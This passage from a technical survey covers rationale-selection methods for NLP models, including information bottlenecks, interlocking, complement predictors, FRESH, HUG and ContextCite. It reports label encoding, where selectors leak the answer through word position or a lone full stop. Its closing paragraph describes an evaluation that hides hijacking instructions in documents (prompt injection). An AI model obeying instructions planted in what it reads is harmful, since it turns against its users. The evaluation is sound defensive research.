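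L = E[ −log q(y | m ⊙ x) ] + β Σⱼ KL(θⱼ ‖ π)

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. In the second term, π is a prior probability of keeping a sentence. The developer sets it to the share of sentences that rationales should contain, such as 0.2. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selector's probability departs from the prior. For a yes-or-no choice it has a closed form:

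KL(θ ‖ π) = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log( (1 − θ)/(1 − π) )

With a prior of 0.2, the penalty for keeping a sentence with probability 0.9 is 0.9 × log 4.5 + 0.1 × log 0.125 = 1.354 − 0.208, or about 1.15 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Paranjape and colleagues set β to 1 in this loss, so the choice lowers the total loss only if it reduces the expected prediction loss by more than 1.15 nats. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.30 to 0.95 would be just enough.

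The penalty depends more on how certain the selector is than on how many sentences it keeps. Keeping a sentence with certainty adds 1.61 nats, dropping it with certainty adds 0.22, and leaving its probability at 0.2 adds nothing. In a ten-sentence document, a selector that keeps two sentences with certainty and drops the rest therefore incurs a penalty of about 5 nats, while one that gives every sentence a probability of 0.2 incurs none, although both keep two sentences on average. The selector should therefore move towards certainty only where this helps the prediction. At test time, the system ranks the sentences by θ and keeps the top share π, without sampling.

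The table gives task scores averaged over five seeds. They are F1 scores for each label, weighted by how common the label is.

| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences kept | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| BERT on the full document | 89.5 | 66.8 | 91.0 |
| Information bottleneck | 84.7 | 62.1 | 84.0 |
| Length penalty with the same target | 83.3 | 61.7 | 81.8 |
| No length control in training | 82.8 | 60.1 | 78.2 |
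| Gold rationales for 25% of training examples | 88.8 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

The bottleneck scores 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than the length penalty but 4.7 to 7 points lower than the full-document model. On FEVER and MultiRC, Glockner and colleagues' one-sentence model came closer to full-document accuracy. On Movies, where that model failed, reading several sentences together clearly helps.

The bottleneck's rationales agree only weakly with those of human annotators. Their token F1 is 42.7 on FEVER, 24.9 on MultiRC and 27.5 on Movies. Selecting the entire document would score 33.7, 29.1 and 35.1, so the bottleneck does better than no selection only on FEVER. Paranjape and colleagues also used gold rationales from the development set to tune their settings, including π. A developer without annotations couldn't do that and might get worse rationales.

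The bottleneck's clearest advantage is control over rationale length. When Paranjape and colleagues sampled masks from the trained selectors, the bottleneck kept 21% of sentences on FEVER, 26% on MultiRC and 42% on Movies, all close to the targets. The length penalty kept 17%, 11% and 38%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the penalty kept 4% against a target of 20%. The penalty applies only above the target, so it does not lengthen rationales that are too short, whereas the bottleneck's divergence term pulls the probabilities toward the target from both sides.

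This control depends on fixing the prior π. When training could also adjust π, the selector kept 98% of the sentences on Movies and 96% on FEVER. The divergence is zero whenever θ equals π, so training can raise both toward 1 and pass every sentence to the predictor without penalty. Adding a penalty proportional to π reduced the shares to 45% and 14%, but the developer then has to choose the size of that penalty, which is another way of choosing the length.

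### Interlocking

Even with good gradients, joint training can settle on the wrong sentences. Suppose the selector favors an uninformative sentence early on. The predictor sees little else and adapts to it. When the selector then tries a better sentence, the predictor handles it badly, the loss goes up, and training pushes the selector back to its first choice. Yu and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. They illustrate it with a two-sentence document whose first sentence is more informative. Both components share the payoffs in the table, which are negative losses, so −1 is the best outcome.

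| | Predictor adapted to sentence 1 | Predictor adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The payoff is highest when both components use sentence 1. But once both use sentence 2, neither can improve the payoff by changing alone. Changing only the selector lowers it from −2 to −10, and changing only the predictor lowers it to −20. This state is a Nash equilibrium.

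With the same numbers, gradual training doesn't move the selector from sentence 2 to sentence 1. Let p be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. The average loss is 20 − 19p with a predictor adapted to sentence 1, and 2 + 8p with one adapted to sentence 2. If the predictor always adapts to whichever sentence gives the lower average loss, that loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. A selector that starts with p below 2/3 therefore moves to p = 0 and stays there.

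Yu and colleagues prove that this shape is general. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The loss under the best predictor is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. It therefore tends to have its low points at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice, and the nearest low point may not be the lowest.

Their remedy, A2R ("attention-to-rationale"), adds a second predictor that reads all the sentences, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it can learn from a useful sentence even when the selector seldom picks it. The selector learns from the second predictor's loss, plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. After training, the developer discards the second predictor, so the final answer comes only from the selected text.

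To test A2R, Yu and colleagues deliberately caused interlocking by first training the predictor only on the opening sentence of each beer review. That sentence is usually about appearance, so it is rarely the right rationale for a palate rating. After ten passes of this pretraining, joint training with Lei and colleagues' design reached a rationale F1 of 5.5 on palate, while A2R reached 45.5. After 20 passes, both scored 0.6. A version of A2R that relied on attention alone also failed after 20 passes, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for training to recover.

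Another test added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, chosen to match the label 75% of the time. On the palate aspect, the original design then selected the first sentence of every test review. Its rationale F1 was only 0.6, but its accuracy was 80.0%, close to A2R's 82.8%. Interlocking can therefore ruin the rationales without lowering accuracy enough to raise suspicion.

The gains were smaller when interlocking was not deliberately induced. A2R raised rationale F1 from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate and from 65.9 to 70.0 on smell. It made almost no difference on appearance, where Yu and colleagues saw no severe interlocking.

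Other work has tried to remove the cause of interlocking. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) trains the selector and predictor separately, using a genetic search that repeatedly varies the best of many candidate models instead of following a gradient. *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) has no separate predictor. Its network starts with the full text, drops words partway through its layers, and uses the remaining words as the rationale. This network cannot interlock in the same way, but the dropped words may have influenced the answer through the remaining words' vectors.

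### Checking the text left out

A selector trained only on the predictor's success can do well without selecting all the evidence, or even any of it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a selector that can predict the label keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then infer the label from the word's position. This problem, called label encoding, can arise from ordinary training. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) gives an example from hotel reviews in which the selector keeps only a full stop and the predictor treats it as a sign of a positive review.

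Yu and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the text that the selector left out. If it succeeds, the selector has missed evidence. The selector's additional penalty is

max( L_p − L_c + h, 0 )

where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is the gap that the developer wants between them. If h is 0.5 and the losses are 0.3 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.4. It disappears once the complement predictor's loss reaches 0.8. Training the complement predictor lowers L_c as far as possible, so the selector can keep the penalty down only by leaving little useful text behind.

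The complement predictor helped most in a variant where a classifier first predicts the label from the full review and passes it to the selector. Without the complement predictor, this variant kept 10% of the words and was 87.1% accurate on beer appearance, close to the 87.6% of a model given the full review, but only 68.4% of the kept words matched the human annotation. Adding the complement predictor raised that precision to 85.7% and lowered accuracy slightly, to 86.2%. In Lei and colleagues' original design, adding it barely changed precision, though recall rose from 80.0% to 85.2% when the selector kept 20% of the words.

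Yu and colleagues also showed people only the words that the selector had left out. People guessed the rating correctly 63.5% of the time when the selector came from the original design. They were correct 58.0% of the time, closer to the 50% expected from chance, when the selector had been trained with both the advance label and the complement predictor.

The complement predictor does not prevent interlocking. In the A2R experiments, the three-network design scored 66.7 on smell and 50.3 on palate, almost the same as the two-network design. The complement predictor also favors longer rationales when a document repeats its evidence. If a selector kept only "Crawford married four times" from the biography in FEVER, the complement predictor could still verify the claim from the next sentence, so the penalty would push the selector to keep both. This is useful for finding all the evidence, but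 not for finding the shortest sufficient rationale.

Brinner and Zarrieß, in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, which they presented in 2024, use one network for all three roles. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network reads the full text and outputs a label, together with a weight between 0 and 1 for every word and every possible label.
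2. The weights produce two altered texts. One fades out the words with low weights for the correct label, and the other fades out the words with high weights.
3. The same network classifies both altered texts. The loss is low if it recognizes the label in the first text but not in the second.
4. Training uses this loss to improve the word weights from step 1. It does not teach the network to classify altered texts.

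The classifier learns from complete texts, so a poor choice of words cannot distort it, and interlocking does not arise. On Movies it reached an F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.930 for the two-network design and 0.955 for the three-network design. Its comprehensiveness was 0.851, compared with 0.210 and 0.354. But Step 3 trains the weights for something close to comprehensiveness, so a high score on that measure is expected. The greater drawback is that the classifier reads the whole text, so its rationales, like post hoc explanations, only estimate what mattered.

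### Training the predictor separately

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training but still restrict what the predictor reads. Their method, FRESH, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Use it to score every word, for example by its attention weights or gradients.
3. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
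4. Train a new classifier on the kept text alone.

The scores in step 2 do not have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because the second classifier produces the final answer and reads only the kept text. Jain and colleagues call this faithful by construction, although the first classifier read the whole document and could have influenced the answer by choosing which text to keep.

The table compares the best variant of each method. Scores are F1 averaged over the labels. SST consists of single sentences from film reviews, and AG News of news items to sort by topic. In Evidence Inference, the model predicts from the abstract of a clinical trial whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome.

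| | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| FRESH | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Lei and colleagues | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | not reported | 0.44 |

FRESH comes within a point of the full-text model on Movies and MultiRC, and it beats both jointly trained methods everywhere except AG News. It also varies less across seeds, with its best variant ranging only from 0.80 to 0.82 on SST. The comparison slightly favors FRESH, because the table reports the best of four variants for FRESH and the best of two for the others. When it scored with gradients instead of attention, FRESH reached only 0.70 on SST.

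Jain and colleagues also asked people to answer MultiRC questions from the passages alone. People were right 69% of the time with FRESH's passages, 65% with random passages of the same length and 87% with gold rationales. On Movies, the figures were 92%, 84% and 99%. FRESH's MultiRC passages were hardly more useful to people than random text, even though the classifier did almost as well with them as with the full document. Atanasova and colleagues found that a model can do fairly well on MultiRC without the document.

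### Learning from a larger model's selections

Joint training is hardest for small networks, because a weak predictor gives its selector a poor training signal. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) addresses this with distillation, training a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher is also a select-then-predict model trained only on task labels, so the method needs no gold rationales.

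The student's loss adds two parts. The first is the usual joint objective, which is the prediction loss plus a penalty for departing from a target length. The second measures how far the student's keep-or-drop probabilities for each word and its label probabilities differ from the teacher's. Both parts use the same temperature, which falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. The high temperature early on blurs the teacher's choices, so the student learns only roughly which words matter. As the temperature falls, those choices become definite and the student has to match them.

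Dai and Goebel tested this on IMDB film reviews, keeping about 10% of the words. The figures are accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Full text | Selected words, without a teacher | Selected words, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 0.914 | 0.912 | – |
| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

With a teacher, both students did better on a tenth of the text than the same networks did on all of it. The full-text networks had no teacher, so this doesn't show that using less text helps. Distillation helped most where joint training had done worst. With 15% of each image, it raised the smallest network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image-classification dataset, from 0.797 to 0.936.

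These results cover only accuracy. Dai and Goebel did not score the rationales against human annotations or run deletion tests. They argue that imitating a teacher makes it harder for the student to develop its own code. But if the teacher encodes its answers in this way, the student will learn that code too.

Two other papers from 2026 use large language models as teachers, and both select sentences. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), several language models classify whether each sentence of a report is evidence for each feature on a list, and the majority vote becomes the label. A small network learns to reproduce these labels, and a separate classifier makes the prediction from the selected sentences, with or without the full report.

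*UltraBERT-JEV* (2026) checks the teacher's proposals before using them as labels. The teacher, a language model, receives the question, the correct answer and the numbered sentences, and makes ten attempts to propose the smallest set of sentences that supports the answer. It then answers the question twice for each set, once without those sentences and once with only those sentences. The change in its probability for the correct answer measures how good the set is. Adding these generated labels to gold rationales raised the average precision of the sentence ranking from 0.53 to 0.55. This small gain doesn't show how well the generated labels would work alone.

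Neither method requires people to mark the additional sentences, but neither learns its rationales from task labels alone. The selection reflects what a large language model identifies as evidence, which may differ from what the small model needs for its prediction.

### Sentences or words

Most of these methods have a record only on words, although many would need little change to select sentences.

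| Method | Units tested | What the final predictor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Words | Selection only |
| Bastings and colleagues | Words | Selection only |
| Complement predictor, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* | Words | Selection only |
| Information bottleneck, Paranjape and colleagues | Sentences, and words in a side experiment | Selection only |
| FRESH, Jain and colleagues | Words and fixed-length passages | Selection only |
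| A2R, Yu and colleagues | Sentences in beer reviews, words in film reviews | Selection only |
| Jiang and colleagues | Words | Full text |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | Words | Full text |
| Dai and Goebel | Words and image patches | Selection only |

Results on selecting words may not carry over to sentences, partly because selecting sentences is a much smaller search problem. An average MultiRC document has about 300 words, which allow roughly 10⁸⁹ masks, while 15 sentences allow 32,768. A sentence selector also can't signal the answer by keeping a lone full stop, though it can still do so by the position of the sentences it picks.

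A word selector can pick informative adjectives from anywhere in a review, while a sentence selector must fill its budget with whole sentences. In a side experiment, Paranjape and colleagues' bottleneck scored 93.5 on Movies and 65.6 on MultiRC when it selected words, compared with 84.0 and 62.1 when it selected sentences. The two versions used different networks, so the unit of selection may not account for the whole difference.

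## Selecting several sentences that must be read together

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question: when did the second season of the television series for which the actress Emily Beecham is best known premiere? An article about the series *Into the Badlands* gives the date, March 19, 2017, but the sentence with the date refers only to "the show", and the question doesn't name the series either. A reader has to find the title in a separate article about Beecham and use it to find the right sentence. The title is the bridging fact that connects the two articles.

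The sentence with the date, read alone, fits the question no better than a sentence about the second season of any other series. The complete rationale has four sentences, two from each article. The first two connect Beecham with the title, and the other two connect the title with the date.

Even if a selector is limited to small sets of sentences, there are too many sets to run a large network on each one. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 sets of four.

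### Combining sentences after reading them separately

The model that answers from one sentence at a time also has a version that answers from two. BERT still reads each sentence separately with the query and turns it into a vector. Glockner and colleagues then combine the vectors of two sentences by taking the larger value at each position (max-pooling), and the final layer computes logits from the result. Twenty sentences therefore need about 20 BERT runs, instead of one for each of the 190 possible pairs.

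A pair of sentences can score higher than either sentence alone. For example, if their vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 3), the pooled vector is (2, 3). A final layer that adds the numbers scores the sentences 2 and 3, and the pair 5. But BERT encodes each sentence separately, so it can't use the title in one to resolve "the show" in the other.

When trained on task labels alone, this version selected a single sentence for 99.0% of MultiRC examples. Glockner and colleagues attribute this partly to max-pooling. The training objective also does little to favor selecting a second sentence, since one is often enough to guess the label. When trained with gold rationales, the same design selected two sentences in 51.4% of cases, so it could select pairs.

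The label-only rationale F1 on MultiRC was 27.5, compared with 21.4 for the one-sentence version. The gain probably comes from variation between training runs, since one of the three one-sentence runs found no gold sentences. It can't come from selecting pairs, because the model hardly ever selected one.

*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains language models to collect evidence from long texts and removes such shortcuts from the training data. It uses a separate model to measure how much each piece of evidence helps, and discards an example if one piece provides most of the value of the full set. This filter needs reference evidence for every example, which a developer with only task labels does not have.

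### Treating the sentence set as a latent variable

Zhao and colleagues' method, HUG (short for "Hop, Union, Generate"), gives a probability to every allowed set of sentences. It has three stages:

1. **Hop.** An encoder reads each document with the question and produces a vector. A small network then scores sets of documents. HotpotQA supplies ten documents per question, of which two are relevant, so there are 45 pairs to score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities p(d | x), where x is the question and d a set of documents.
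2. **Union.** Within each document dᵢ, the model scores sets of sentences zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities p(zᵢ | dᵢ, x). The encoder reads neighboring sentences together, so each sentence's vector reflects some of its context. The rationale z combines the sets from all the chosen documents.
3. **Generate.** A second network reads only the question and the text of the chosen sentences, and writes the answer y with probability p(y | z, x).

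Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole chain:

p(d, z, y | x) = p(d | x) · ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ | dᵢ, x) · p(y | z, x)

Since the right documents and sentences are unknown, HUG adds up the probability of the correct answer over every way of reaching it. Training maximizes the logarithm of that sum, the marginal likelihood:

log Σ_d Σ_z p(d, z, y | x)

To see how this teaches selection, take a single document with three candidate sets.

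| Set | Probability of selecting it | Probability of the correct answer from it | Product | Share of the total | Share minus selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.161 | −0.339 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.774 | +0.474 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.065 | −0.135 |

The last column is the gradient of the objective with respect to each set's score. Training raises the score of B because B's share of the correct answer's probability is larger than its selection probability. HUG sums over the candidate sets instead of sampling one, so it avoids the sampling noise of REINFORCE.

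The full sum still requires too much computation, because the generator has to run once for each set. A MultiRC document of 15 sentences has 575 sets of up to three sentences. HUG includes only the 80 to which the selector currently assigns the highest probability. On HotpotQA, it keeps ten document pairs and nine sentence sets for each pair. On FEVER, it allows only sets of consecutive sentences, which are few enough that it can compute the sum exactly.

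Under this top-K approximation, a set outside the top 80 contributes nothing to the sum, so the gradient lowers its score even if it is the right one. To make a prediction, HUG takes the most probable documents, then the most probable sentences within them, and runs the generator once.

A developer without gold rationales also has to decide which saved version of the model to keep. Zhao and colleagues chose the one with the best answer F1 on validation data. On HotpotQA, that version had a rationale F1 of 67.1, compared with 65.8 for the version chosen by the likelihood of the answers.

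### How well HUG finds the evidence

The table compares HUG with two other systems. One is RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which, as adapted by Zhao and colleagues, scores each sentence separately and returns the top three. The other is supervised and learns from gold rationales. MuSiQue is a dataset whose questions combine several simpler ones.

| | HotpotQA rationale F1 | HotpotQA answer F1 | MuSiQue rationale F1 | MuSiQue answer F1 |
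|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, small | 49.0 | 62.8 | 32.0 | 24.2 |
| HUG, small | 67.1 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 25.1 |
| HUG, large | 72.5 | 73.5 | 44.4 | 39.1 |
| Supervised | 87.4 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 52.3 |

Large HUG trails the supervised system by 15 points on HotpotQA and by 31 on MuSiQue. This may be partly because the generator answers poorly. If it can't produce the correct answer even from the right set of sentences, training doesn't favor that set over the others.

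Scoring documents jointly matters most when one document is needed to see that another is relevant. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of HUG that scores each document separately. On questions with a bridging fact, its rationale F1 was 55.2, compared with 71.0 for joint scoring. On questions that compare two things, whose documents can be found independently, the separate version scored 78.9 and the joint version 78.1. One bridging question asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an earl of Northumbria, went to live. The separate version chose an article about a publisher called Two Rivers Press. The article about York names the rivers, but another article is needed to link Copsi to York.

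Answer F1 on the bridging questions fell much less, from 75.7 to 71.6, so the separate version must often have answered correctly from the wrong evidence. This is easy on some questions, such as one that asks which country two airports are in, where either airport's article is enough.

On MultiRC, small HUG reached a rationale F1 of 48.4, compared with 27.5 for the two-sentence version of Glockner and colleagues' model. Modeling sets of sentences accounts for only a small part of this gain, because RAG scored 44.9 by taking the top two sentences. HUG and RAG also use a larger network than Glockner and colleagues' model and pose the task differently. HUG's generator writes out all the candidate answers to a question, each marked correct or wrong, so the model chooses one rationale per question, as the annotators did. Glockner and colleagues' model instead chooses a rationale for each candidate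 answer.

The generator was essential on MultiRC. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a classifier, rationale F1 fell from 48.4 to 20.0, while on FEVER it rose slightly, from 81.5 to 82.0. If a classifier answers a MultiRC question without using the document, as it often can, it gives the correct answer the same probability whichever set of sentences is selected. Each set's share of the total then equals its selection probability, so the selector gets no training signal. A generator has to predict every word of the answers, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this makes better use of the supervision.

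HUG takes about 3.2 hours to train on MultiRC, compared with 7 minutes for Glockner and colleagues' method, mostly because HUG runs the generator on 80 sets per example.

### A problem in the published scoring formula

Zhao and colleagues give the score of a sentence set as

g(z, x) = v · (average of the vectors of the sentences in z)

where v is a list of learned weights. Because this formula is linear, a set's score is the average of its sentences' individual scores. An average can never exceed its largest member. If two sentences score 3.0 and 2.0, the pair scores 2.5, and the better sentence wins alone. Under this formula HUG would always select one sentence per document, apart from ties. It could never return all four sentences about Beecham and her series.

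The paper's appendix suggests that the program may work differently. It describes a possible scorer for large document sets as similar to the sentence scorer. This scorer adds up the vectors and passes the sum through a small nonlinear network, which can score a pair of sentences higher than either sentence alone.

The reported results are compatible with both versions. On HotpotQA, selecting one sentence from each of two documents already gives a two-sentence rationale. On MultiRC, large HUG gets a rationale F1 of 55.6. A selector that always picked exactly one gold sentence would get about 61, given how many sentences the gold rationales contain.

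Anyone rebuilding HUG should use the nonlinear version, because if the individual sentence scores were simply added, the best set would be every sentence with a positive score, up to the size limit, even if those sentences repeated each other. They should also report how many sentences the model selects on average.

### Help from outside the task labels

Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2019), in *Quick and (not so) Dirty*, choose sets of sentences without any training. They look for sentences that are relevant, overlap little with each other, and together cover as much of the question and candidate answer as possible. On MultiRC, the selected sentences scored 5.4 F1 points higher than those from a strong search baseline. However, the method needs a candidate answer, and it does not take into account which sentences help the predictor.

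Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, use a model trained for natural language inference. They first adapt it with gold rationales for 10% of the training examples, then use it to classify each sentence in the remaining documents as supporting the query, contradicting it or doing neither. Sentences whose classification matches the task label become training targets for the selector. On MultiRC this gave a rationale F1 of 56.4, hardly better than the 55.6 that large HUG reached without any gold rationales.

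When sentences are judged one at a time, a sentence that only supplies a bridging fact neither supports nor contradicts the query, so it becomes a negative example. The effect was largest on BoolQ, where gold rationales can be six consecutive sentences long. There the selector kept a fifth as many sentences as the annotators did, and its rationale F1 was 29.6, compared with 76 for a selector trained on all the gold rationales.

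Yeo and colleagues did not measure sufficiency, because they assume that a predictor restricted to the selected text is faithful. But their selector and predictor share an encoder, so the restriction holds only if that encoder processes the selected sentences again without the rest of the document.

*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) trains small language models to search for documents. It rewards a model for how much of the full set of relevant documents it has found, because a model could earn a reward for finding any relevant document with a single hit. These sets don't require annotators, since a language model writes each question from a chain of documents, and that chain serves as the evidence. The same idea could supply sets of sentences, but the method works with whole documents.

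### Reading everything and rewarding a good selection

Atanasova and colleagues give BERT the query and the whole document at once. The model estimates the probability that each sentence belongs to the rationale, and predicts the label from these probabilities and a representation of the full input. It can therefore use earlier sentences to interpret a phrase like "the show", but its answer can also depend on sentences outside the rationale.

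To connect the answer to the rationale, they add a reward during training. The model draws a selection from its sentence probabilities and makes two more predictions, one from the selected sentences and one from the rest. The reward is

R = N_selected − N_rest − |share selected − λ|

N_selected measures sufficiency by counting the examples that keep their original label when the model reads only the selected sentences. N_rest counts those that keep it when the model reads only the remaining sentences. A low N_rest suggests that the selection leaves out no important evidence. The developer sets λ, the target share of sentences. Since the selection is a random draw, training uses REINFORCE.

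The table shows the percentage of test examples that kept their label, for models that also learned from gold rationales.

| | Selected sentences only, no reward | Selected sentences only, with reward | Other sentences only, no reward | Other sentences only, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 85.1 | 97.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 |
| MultiRC | 81.7 | 82.3 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Movies | 94.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 | 91.3 |

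The reward greatly improved sufficiency on FEVER and changed little elsewhere. One FEVER claim is that Zoey Deutch did not play Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. Without the reward, the model correctly refuted this claim but displayed a sentence about Deutch's birth and nationality. With the reward, it displayed the sentence that lists the role.

Completeness remained poor even with the reward, as the sentences left out of the rationale preserved 83.6% of the FEVER labels. Repeated evidence explains some of this, but the claims probably explain more, since the model without the reward was still 75.7% accurate when it read no document.

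With gold rationales, the reward raised the model's rationale F1 on MultiRC only from 78.3 to 78.6. Another training signal, data consistency, raised it to 79.4. This signal penalizes the model for changing its sentence scores when random words are masked. Glockner and colleagues' two-sentence version, also trained with gold rationales, reached 51.4.

Without gold rationales, the added signals had mixed effects on rationale F1.

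| | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels only | 56.1 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| With the sufficiency and completeness reward | 51.6 | 24.4 | 64.6 |
| With data consistency | 46.9 | 38.1 | 63.8 |

The reward helped on film reviews but not on the other two datasets. The MultiRC scores vary by several points between runs, so the smaller differences there mean little. If a model can predict the label from the query alone, it will predict the same label whichever sentences it reads, so the reward does not favor the right ones.

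Atanasova and colleagues' label-only results show a lack of agreement with annotators. This is a narrower finding than their conclusion that a model needs human rationales to base its predictions on the right evidence. The label-only rationales could still be faithful, because they report how often labels stay the same for the models trained with gold rationales but not for the label-only models.

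### What is left of the guarantee

*Explainable Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) also lets the model read everything, but selects sentences one at a time, basing each choice on the earlier ones. For example, a sentence that names a series can lead to one about its second season. During training, the model tries three sequences of sentences and answers from each one alone. It keeps the sequence whose answer best matches both the correct answer and the model's own answer from the full text. If the match is close enough, training makes the model more likely to select those sentences. Otherwise, it makes the model less likely to select them.

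Its label-only rationale F1 is about 67 on HotpotQA and 35 on MuSiQue, close to that of small HUG. One pass through the training data took 2.4 hours, compared with 5.8 for HUG. The final answer still comes from a layer with access to every word of every document. On HotpotQA, answers from the full text and answers from the selected sentences alone overlapped by 84.9 F1 on average, so the selected sentences often, but not always, account for the answer.

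The methods differ in how much an unselected sentence can affect the result.

| Method | Context used to choose sentences | What produces the answer | Can deleting an unselected sentence change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues, one or two sentences | None beyond each sentence and the query | The selected sentences | No |
| HUG | Neighboring sentences and other documents | The text of the selected sentences | Yes, by changing the selection |
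| Atanasova and colleagues | Whole document | The whole document | Yes |
| *Explainable Multi-Hop Question Answering* | Whole document | All the documents | Yes |

We know exactly which text HUG's generator read, but not why the selector chose it, since the choice may have depended on sentences outside the rationale. For the last two methods, developers can only measure the connection between rationale and answer, and a high score on test data does not rule out a different result on the next document.

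A developer can restore the restriction as FRESH does, by having a second predictor answer from the selected text alone, but this will change some answers. In Atanasova and colleagues' MultiRC experiment, the model changed its label for about 18% of examples when it read only the selected sentences, even after training with the reward.

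## Finding the sentences that an already trained model used

Often the model is a large language model that someone else has trained, and a user wants to know which sentences in a document it used to answer a question. The model read the whole document, so any sentence could have affected the answer, and retraining it as a select-then-predict system is usually impractical. The user can instead run the model again on altered copies of the document, or ask it to cite the sentences it used.

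### Deleting one sentence at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out scoring. Suppose a language model reads the Joan Crawford biography and answers "four" when asked how many times she married. Each sentence j then gets the score

score(j) = log p(answer | document) − log p(answer | document without sentence j)

A sentence's score is how much the log probability of the model's original answer falls when the sentence is deleted. The original answer's probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the answer given the text before it, so the model doesn't need to write a new answer. If deleting a sentence halves the probability, the sentence scores log 2, or about 0.69.

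Leave-one-out needs one call to the model for every sentence, which takes a lot of compute for long texts. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 42 sentences per example in HotpotQA and 166 in TyDi QA, where the context is an entire Wikipedia article. The longest article has 872. A newer method, ARC-JSD (Li and colleagues, 2026), also deletes sentences one at a time, but it measures how far the model's predictions shift as a whole. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that ARC-JSD needs one call per deletion plus one more.

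Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the ones that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text places John in Boston, then Charlie in New York, and then says "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

ContextCite deletes many sentences at once and works out afterwards which deletions mattered:

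1. Draw a random mask that keeps each sentence with probability one half.
2. Give the model the question and the kept sentences, and compute the probability p of its original answer.
3. Convert p to log-odds, y = log(p/(1 − p)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but a straight line can, so log-odds are easier to fit.
4. Repeat for 32 masks and fit the linear formula y ≈ b + Σ wⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is 1 if the mask keeps sentence j and 0 if not.
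5. Use the weight wⱼ as the score of sentence j.

The fitted formula is called a surrogate because it stands in for the language model. LIME, the older method for classifiers, works similarly but gives more weight to copies that are close to the original text.

Documents often have more than 32 sentences, and an ordinary regression cannot determine the weights of, for example, 98 sentences from 32 results. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a generated statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In theory, the number of model calls needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

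The calls can run in parallel, and the same 32 calls can be used for every statement in a response. Each new question or document requires a new surrogate, and this added computation motivates *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025).

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the fit on random masks that the regression has not used. For each mask, they add up the weights of the kept sentences, then measure the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A correlation of 1 means that the surrogate ranked all the masks correctly. They suggest that users run this check on a few held-out masks before trusting the scores for a particular answer. A high correlation shows that the surrogate predicts the model's behavior on half-deleted documents, which may differ from its behavior on the full text.

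They also measured how far the probability of the answer fell when they deleted the one, three or five top-ranked sentences. Across two language models and three datasets, ContextCite matched or beat gradients, attention weights, textual similarity and leave-one-out. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In another test, they hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. This test is easy because a successful attack usually changes the whole response. In one of the failures, the instruction only made the model mention a particular variety of pool.

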